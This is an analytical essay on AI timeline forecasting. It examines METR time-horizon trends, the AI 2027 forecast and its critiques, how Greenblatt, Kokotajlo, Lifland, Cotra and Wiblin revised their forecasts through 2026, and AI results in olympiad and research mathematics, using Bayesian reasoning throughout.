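A gradual bend is also harder to detect than a sudden change of pace, because a slightly steeper straight line fits most of it. If the analyst in the earlier worked example did not know the starting pace, the bend would take about 24 months to reach two standard errors. By then the horizon would have grown about 400-fold, to some ten working weeks. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took 16 hours, so the suite would have run out of tasks long before the bend could be detected.

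After 14 months, the analyst would have only about a 5% chance of detecting the bend, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Someone who gave the curve a 45% chance and saw no sign of it by then should have lowered that estimate to about 44%.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its critic

Kokotajlo was already working on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. He and several co-authors published it in April 2025. He later said that they had formed their views on timelines and written most of the scenario before METR's chart appeared. However, the chart played a large part in a forecast that accompanied the scenario.

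*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. One of its two methods extended METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80% success, with a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, 45% that doubling times would stay constant and 10% that they would lengthen. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%.

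The forecast date depended heavily on whether doubling times stayed constant or shrank. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks. With his central values, reaching that horizon takes about 73 months if doubling times stay constant and about 37 if they shrink. Jurkovic put the required horizon at a month and a half, which takes 45 months with constant doubling times and 29 with shrinking ones. Both then allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, which shortened all of these times. The method gave each of them a median of 2027, but after they weighed factors outside the model, Lifland's own median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

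In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, worked out the equation behind the curve. The curve reaches infinity after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the reduction, whatever the starting horizon or target. Before the end of 2029, even a model that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass a target of a trillion years. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% figure as certain, despite its importance. The central curve also fitted METR's past data badly once it included their allowance for faster research.

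titotal fitted two curves to METR's results to show how little they constrained forecasts. In the first, each doubling of the time horizon took about 8% less time than the last. The second curve also steepened, but more gently. Both fitted the 11 data points almost equally well, yet by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

titotal doubted the skills argument too. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. The faster pace of 2024 was weak support as well, since a single step up to a faster but steady exponential would explain it.

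Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding mistakes, paid a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of them. Lifland dropped one supporting argument, about the shrinking delay between training and release, after titotal showed that it pointed towards slower growth. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was plausible, and they defended publishing an imperfect model because it let others see and criticise their reasoning.

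A revision in May, before the critique came out, moved Lifland's median under the horizon method from 2027 to 2029 and treated the rate of shrinkage as uncertain. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and disclosed a coding error. The error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime, which made the median date about nine months too early. A new model replaced the old one at the end of that month.

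*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside review of the exchange, traces much of the disagreement to how closely each side thought a model must match past data. titotal was right that METR's results gave no reason to prefer this curve to a gentler one. But even if this curve were correct, it would barely have shown in those results, so its absence was little evidence against it. Only the skills argument could support the 45%, so readers who found that argument weak had good reason to choose a much lower figure.

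### Waiting for the summer

In spring 2025, Kokotajlo said he would wait before revising his timeline again. He had recently moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. If the trend in horizons was already accelerating, he wrote, "it'll be clear by the summer", and he would then shorten his timeline.

GPT-5 came out in August. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gave METR's results for the model, which were task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. One reader, β-redex, considered the 25 minutes strong evidence against the AI 2027 curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year on the scenario's chart. Another, Aaron Staley, noted that the scenario put the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 85% by the end of August. The actual figure was about 75%.

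Lifland agreed that progress looked slower than in the scenario, and said it was fair to judge the team by its chart. But the line on that chart was a simplified sketch and did not come from the model. Using the forecast's central values and leaving out any speedup of research by AI, shrinking doubling times would have given an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 20 minutes at the end of 2025, a third of what the chart showed. Lifland also reran the model, keeping only runs with superexponential growth and a superhuman coder in 2027, and found that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict them.

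GPT-5's 50% time horizon favoured a doubling time of about four months over the old seven, but it could not show whether doubling times were constant or shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 54 minutes in late February, and GPT-5 reached 137 minutes five and a half months later. Steady four-month doublings would have given 138 minutes, and doublings that start at four months and shrink by 10% would have given 140. The seven-month pace would have given only 92.

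The forecast's starting doubling time of 4.5 months implied an 80% time horizon of 34 minutes if the doubling time stayed constant and 35 minutes if it kept shrinking. METR measured GPT-5's at 25 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes. This was modest evidence against the starting pace and almost none against the claim that growth would accelerate. Kokotajlo had named his test in advance, which was good practice, but a few months of data could test only how fast horizons were growing.

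### How early the effect would begin

Ryan Greenblatt expected superexponential growth to matter eventually but disagreed with Kokotajlo about when. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published two weeks after GPT-5's release, he expected task lengths to double about every 170 days over the following two years. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as that, on average, before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He reported that Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

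He gave three reasons. First, a plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings, while a faster-than-exponential curve needed extra assumptions. Second, he thought that people's skills become fully general only at tasks of a few months. Someone who can handle those can probably handle a project of a few years, but being good at week-long tasks is not enough for work that takes several months. Third, he expected AIs to reach this generality at longer task lengths than people do.

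Greenblatt's odds were for a steeper curve than AI 2027's. Going from GPT-5's 25-minute tasks to month-long tasks takes between eight and nine doublings. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the average doubling time would be about 30% shorter than the first. For the average to be half the first, each doubling would have to take about 20% less time than the last. A forecaster could therefore accept Greenblatt's odds and still think a gentler speed-up quite likely. Greenblatt also saw a plausible case for slightly superexponential growth over those two years.

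### The record to November 2026

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 110 days. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new suite of harder, easily checked tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. The doubling time was much shorter than the 170 days Greenblatt had expected, but longer than the 85 days that would count as a strong early effect.

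If horizons had grown from one hour for 20 months, with a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter, they would have reached about 96 hours. Steady four-month doublings would have given 32 hours. The measured 27 hours is therefore evidence against the steeper version of Kokotajlo's curve, at least for public models. But the measurement fits a version in which the first doubling took 5.1 months and each later one was 10% shorter, in which case the next would take about three months. It fits steady doublings of 4.2 months equally well.

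The 3.6-month figure does not distinguish between them, because it is an average and does not show whether later doublings were shorter than earlier ones. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put the pace at tenfold a year, which is also one doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed this pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once this training took a sizeable share of their computing power. By November the public record showed neither that slowdown nor a clear further acceleration.

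Measurement is weakest for the longest tasks, where an upward curve in the trend would be most visible. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and estimated the lengths of the rest. Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours that spring, but the uncertainty interval was wide enough to fit a trend of almost any shape.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the fast pace hard to dismiss. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If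 it did, the human times on those tasks would be too short for a fair comparison, and recent models' horizons would look too low, which could hide a real upward bend in the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian test Kokotajlo's idea more directly by estimating how hard tasks of each length are for AIs. If he is right, difficulty should level off as tasks get longer. They found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, but beyond it difficulty rose steadily up to the longest tasks, which were about 30 hours. They warn that the trend could be flat or steep past that point, and that METR's usual method would not reveal this because it assumes a straight line. There was still no evidence on tasks lasting months or years, the lengths that matter most to the argument.

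Horizons on ordinary work may also differ greatly from those on test suites. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Four months is too short to establish the shape of the growth curve, but such a large gap in horizon length is a strong reason not to read the scenario's curve as a forecast of what AI can do in a real workplace.

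The AI 2027 team did shorten its timelines that month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the largest single reason was METR's estimate of the pace of progress inside Anthropic, so the revision is not a sign that the horizon data had begun to curve upward.

The next year of data may not settle whether growth is speeding up either. Starting from 27 hours and a 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, task lengths would reach about 270 hours a year later under steady growth, or about 390 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. That difference is smaller than the possible error in the human times. After two years, task lengths would reach about 1.4 working years under steady growth and nearly 19 with shrinking doubling times.

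## Forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 and reversed in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, changed his timeline twice in little more than a year. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered this to about 15% after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by April 2026 he had raised it to just under 30%. Other well-known forecasters moved in the same directions at about the same times, although the leading models kept improving at roughly the same fast pace.

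### The jump that did not come

Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might soon improve sharply, because companies were still using little computing power for reinforcement learning and could quickly use far more, and because larger training runs might start to work well. In that case, Redwood Research explains, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. They might also have come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified and scored 75% to 80% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

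Companies did scale up, but GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes. Still, by Greenblatt's figures, horizons had grown faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He thought o3 might have given the 2025 pace a one-time boost.

Even 135-day doublings were too slow for Greenblatt's early date. He thought AI might start to speed up research substantially once it could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. GPT-5's horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes, and with 135-day doublings, horizons would not reach a month until autumn 2028. He expected AI to need well over a year after that to do all research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to do the rest of the research. Reaching month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would take doublings every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. He now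 thought full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough that broke the trend.

His forecast for the start of 2033 hardly changed, from 50% to 45%. He thought another year of fast progress was a reason to raise it, since that made AI less likely to level off soon, but he gave more weight to the missing jump.

Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% took his odds from 0.33 to 0.18, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53 for the evidence. Hardly any of the drop came from the passing of time. If he had put 2 of his 25 percentage points on automation before August 2025, ruling those out would have left him at 23/98, or 23.5%.

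The rule for missing evidence shows what someone would have to believe to justify a drop of this size. Suppose the signal is the eight-hour horizon, and it had a 10% chance of appearing even if automation was not coming by 2029. A ratio of 0.53 then requires q, the chance of seeing the signal if automation was coming, to be about 52%. If the signal had appeared, the same numbers would have raised his probability from 25% to about 63%.

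A q of 52% seems high. Horizons would have had to double every seven or eight weeks to rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes in February to eight hours in August. If they had doubled every 96 days, as on Greenblatt's own early path, they would have reached just under three hours, not far above what METR measured for GPT-5. That result was therefore strong evidence against a sudden jump but only weak evidence against steady, very fast growth. With a q of 30%, his estimate would have fallen only to about 21%. A drop to 15% was defensible only if much of his original 25% had depended on a jump that year, and his account suggests that it did.

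### Whether one release was enough to go on

One reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible rather than to show the best it could do. Greenblatt replied, in the comments on Redwood Research's blog, that most of his update had not come from GPT-5. The release had prompted him to write up how his views had changed over the year. GPT-5 was close to what he expected by then, since his median forecast shortly before its release was a horizon of 2.75 hours.

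Companies also hold stronger models than they release. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the company would not release a model that capable for "many months". A commenter quoted by Redwood Research inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models, but still thought an unexpectedly good or bad GPT-5 would be informative.

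If companies always release models about six months after building them, every point on the chart is six months late but the slope is unchanged. The delay therefore has little effect on a forecaster who tracks the doubling time, but one who is waiting for an eight-hour horizon by August could easily miss an unreleased model that had already reached it. By February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so public evidence of an eight-hour horizon came roughly six months after the date Greenblatt had in mind.

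Other readers worried about relying so heavily on METR's data. In forum comments on a copy of the Redwood Research post, one reader suspected that software engineering might be surprisingly easy to automate, because companies could generate training tasks from real code at scale and better AIs would help them collect more. Another agreed that easy gains remained but thought the recent four-month doublings already reflected such gains, so the fast trend would continue without accelerating further. METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time fits the second view better.

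### Pessimism on a steady trend

Public reactions to GPT-5 were much harsher than Greenblatt's. *New Scientist* ran a headline saying the model's modest gains suggested that progress was slowing, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Meta's François Fleuret saw a plateau and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. Its author had also dismissed the model at first, but then decided that this was too hasty. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford thought the model should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations, since it was "very on-trend".

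People expected a leap from GPT-5 partly because of its name. OpenAI had reportedly considered giving that name to several earlier models, including o1 and o3, so much of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached the public under other names. GPT-5 was bound to look like a small step from o3, released four months earlier.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that GPT-5 and other recent models fell in the middle of the ECI's faster trend. The index alone therefore gave no reason for this delay of more than two years.

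Wiblin describes some better reasons for lengthening timelines. People had hoped that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also get good at tasks such as booking a flight, but this mostly did not happen. More than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models also seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but they did not have enough chips to keep multiplying it. This explained why progress might slow, and forecasters could reasonably act on it before any slowdown appeared in the scores.

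The argument about thinking time later became much weaker. Redwood Research found that the cost of using AI on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin had already admitted that he was unsure of his explanation, because companies kept finding something new to scale whenever returns diminished.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, also pushed its dates back. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains many of the changes. In August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029. In November he moved it to around 2030 because events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Greenblatt had partly persuaded him in August, so a reader who treated their August revisions as independent would have counted some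 of the same evidence twice.

Lifland's reasons had less to do with new AI models. He moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, before GPT-5, after correcting the group's timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a replacement timelines model. Several newspapers made the group's change look larger than it was by comparing its earlier most likely year, 2027, with a later median. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so the two would have differed even if nobody had changed their mind.

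### Why agents seemed to arrive overnight

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in between, and thousands of programmers found they could leave it to do sizeable projects alone. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that this surprised him too, and that he could see no progress on the obstacles people had blamed, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job.

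The ECI kept rising at its faster pace while forecasters lengthened their timelines and then shortened them again. Wiblin's explanation is that models gradually became less likely to make a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing. At 99.5% the chance is 61%, and at 99.8% it is 82%. A smooth improvement can therefore turn a tool that people avoid into one they rely on within a few months.

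Karpathy changed his mind because using the new agents gave him evidence about how useful they had become. This was much weaker evidence about whether progress had sped up. A forecaster who already expected the trend to continue should have updated only to the extent that the agents exceeded that expectation.

### Cotra's forecast and its replacement

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts stayed close to the trend. Alongside her 24-hour median for the longest time horizon, she predicted an ECI record of 169 for December, almost exactly what the existing pace implied. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she also reviewed her 2025 forecasts. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue, predicting a combined annualised revenue of $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the reported figure was $30.5 billion. This record gave her no obvious reason to raise her benchmark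 forecasts above the trend.

She gave up on the 24-hour figure within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

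Kinniment and colleagues' November results suggest that Cotra's first forecast was better. They put the best public models at 27 hours, close to her original median and far below her revised one. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, and it leaves out internal models. But if horizons doubled every 3.6 months on the way to 27 hours, the best model in February would have been at about five hours on the new scale. Cotra had warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy, and five hours is just below the bottom of its 95% interval. Her revision projected ten months of fast growth from that one estimate, which may well have been too high.

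She was more careful about the full automation of AI research, which she defined as the point where firing a leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. In January she gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Several forecasters told her that was too high, but after Opus 4.6 it again seemed about right to her, because she could no longer see any solid trend that ruled out full automation by then. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point in March, writing in a passage Wiblin quotes that forecasters were now "flying blind". Losing evidence against an early date is a reason to stop discounting it, but does not by itself make that date likely.

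### Greenblatt's reversal

Greenblatt mostly changed his mind in February 2026 and explained why that April in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done much better than he expected. This alone did not change his view much, because some models will land above a trend, but then Opus 4.6 beat his raised expectations too. He had also seen AIs complete easily checked software projects that would take people months or years. Because he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, he now thought progress would be faster than in 2025. He had previously expected it to be a bit slower.

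Some of what he saw supported longer timelines. AIs still had poor judgement on tasks without a clear measure of success, and their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. They also made many foolish mistakes when he tried to automate his own safety research.

The "bit below 30%" is not quite comparable with the earlier 15%. Greenblatt gave 30% for a weaker milestone, when a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, when firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. Going from 15% to 26% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.0, while going to 29% would imply 2.3. The earlier update had a ratio of 0.53, so the two nearly cancel (0.53 times 2.0 is 1.06). His probability was back to about its January 2025 level, but with fifteen months less for the remaining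 progress, so by his estimate AI was somewhat further along than he would have guessed then.

The reversal does not show that 15% was a mistake. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, so someone at 15% can see up to a 58% chance (0.15/0.26) of later being at 26%. In August 2025 Greenblatt had named a result he thought plausible, waited for it and revised when it failed to appear. The weaker part of his reasoning was how much he inferred from eight months of data, and the following winter's models gave him good grounds to reverse.

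Greenblatt's second update may also have been too large. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong calculated that the latest trend put month-long tasks at 80% reliability only about six months earlier than his August post had, while his median for full automation had moved about two years earlier, to early 2031. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research and an earlier start to superexponential growth. He also said that his views were not very stable, and soon afterwards he moved his forecast slightly later again. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him that summer, still gives Greenblatt's median as 2031.

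### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had published a scenario with dated predictions, so it could also update by comparing each prediction with events and estimating the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario puts a development 12 months after its starting point and it takes 18, progress is running at two-thirds of the predicted pace. A forecaster can then adjust the later dates in proportion, without waiting for anyone to confirm a break in a trend.

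Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The results varied widely between measures. By mid-2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen by only about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, compared with June in the scenario.

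The grade for time horizons depended on which curve counted as the prediction. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published chart, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model.

By July the group's preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%, and a later AI Futures Project update gives a range of roughly 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may have come from the group dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from its count, including the SWE-bench one, which had gone badly. A pace of 75% implies full automation of coding in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% implies early 2028.

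*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts in April. Their main milestone was the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

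| Forecast | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | About 26% |
| Kokotajlo: median for AGI | 2028 | 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Lifland: median for AGI | 2031 | 2035 | Mid-2033 |

Most of the April change came from measurements. METR's new task suite showed a steeper trend, and the latest models followed it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgement that was not based on the trend, lowering the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

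In a simple calculation, growing from a one-hour horizon to three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Four-month doublings reduce this to 50 months, and lowering the target to one year, because of Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, reduces it to 44. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it lets doubling times shrink, but the faster measured pace accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction in this calculation, which shows that he was mainly following the data.

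In the later update, the group also forecast when the automated coder would arrive using revenue and how much AI was speeding up programmers. Both methods gave dates close to the one from time horizons, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, though they tried to do so without looking at the results.

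Wiblin recorded his own reassessment in July 2026 and brought his AGI timeline forward by about a year. He sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. Useful agents had come about a year earlier than he might have guessed, revenue had grown faster, and longer thinking had cost less than he feared. But AIs were still bad at messy work such as running a café in Stockholm, where an AI manager had let the bank balance fall from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. METR's chart, with horizons doubling every four months, did not change his forecast because he had expected that trend to continue.

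## From olympiad gold to research mathematics

AI advanced in mathematics faster than almost anyone had forecast. In July 2025, earlier than most forecasters had expected, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

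### The odds on a gold medal

IMO contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. Roughly the top 8% win gold.

Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their odds in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, for at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, an AI built beforehand could win gold, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, but at one point he described this as the chance that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, a few months after the last contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter condition that the AI be built before the contest. The 2025 results met that condition, and Christiano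 conceded.

He had also written that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. He thought gold unlikely, so for his expected updates to balance, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%. He had based his odds of gold on past problems and medal thresholds, because there was almost "no trend to extrapolate".

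The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025 | 8% | Yes |
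| Christiano | Hardest problem solved at one of them | 4% | No |
| Yudkowsky | Ability to win gold by the end of 2025 | At least 16% | Yes |
| Superforecasters | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Domain experts | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes |

An 8% event happens fairly often, so the gold medal alone is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it 8%. The tournament's record is stronger evidence because participants also underestimated scores on three other AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Multiplying the probabilities for all four results gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The four questions were not independent, since anyone who expects slow AI progress will miss all of them together, but that shared error is itself a reason to revise the expectation. The four results are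 a poor reason to prefer the experts in general, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved.

Other forecasters had already shortened their timelines considerably before the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces median predictions for the first AI gold medal, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. That month, specialised systems from Google scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result, but traders on prediction markets still thought gold in 2025 was unlikely.

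### How much the medals should count

Shortly before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI explained in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) which results would impress him. He gave AlphaProof, the main system behind Google's silver, a 70% chance of gold, but warned that it might get there by grinding through cases. He expected less from general-purpose language models. He gave a 60% chance that one would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 (usually the hardest of each day) or find a really creative solution.

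Two language models then solved problems 1 to 5. Burnham nevertheless argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals showed little. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6, which neither model solved, at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a model that could solve problems rated up to 30 and one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have scored 35 points. The result therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two levels of ability.

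Burnham had given the event a 5% chance, but it was fair of him to discount it afterwards, because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, the highest share for a third problem in ten years. Neither that figure nor Chen's ratings depend on how the AIs did. Burnham also admitted at the time that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. He credited them with a gain in reliability, since each had a single submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. This was probably the most useful part of the result for anyone wondering about research mathematics, where one gap can invalidate a long argument.

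One forum commenter made a much bolder forecast, that public models would pass a time horizon of 90 minutes at 80% success by December 2025. This was close to the 98 minutes that a doubling time of 3.45 months predicted. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold in 2025 required solving five of the six problems, so a model with that time horizon should win gold more often than not (about 66% of the time, if its successes on the six problems are independent). OpenAI staff expected to release a model this good around the end of the year.

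A long enough horizon would make gold likely, but gold doesn't establish a long horizon, because a model could also win when the problems are easy, as five of these were. Google's medal added less support than it might seem to, since both companies faced the same six problems. METR's horizon also comes mostly from software tasks, so skill at contest mathematics may not carry over. The prediction still turned out fairly well. The longest measured horizon in January 2026, about five hours at 50% success, corresponds to roughly 50 to 75 minutes at 80%, and METR later put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The commenter was nearly right about the pace, but only METR's own data gave good reason to expect it.

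OpenAI's account of its methods was potentially more informative than its score. Its researchers said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and hours of thinking time, with very little work specific to the contest. One of them, Sheryl Hsu, said she would not be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the following year. She was right, but outsiders could not check how general the method was, and OpenAI's staff had reason to be enthusiastic whether or not it was. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said he had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but had been unable to help the research mathematicians there.

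### Litt's warning and his change of mind

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the sceptical case in a reaction quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Litt called the medals immensely impressive, then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". Contestants spend an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been.

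In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Going from under 25% to over 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 3.

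AI had not yet solved a famous problem, but there was better evidence than contest scores. In early 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems ten research mathematics problems. As many as eight appear to have been at least partly within their reach, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Litt said this was better than he had expected, and he had been slowly revising his views all year. In an earlier conversation, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he had said that models had not really succeeded at problems that require creativity. He changed his mind about AI's prospects once it produced results on the kind of work he had doubted it could do.

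### Six months of open problems

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the disproof as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize.

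Then, on 6 October, the company released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. The most startling result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis holds that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their real parts were known to be less than 1, but nobody had proved any fixed bound below 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

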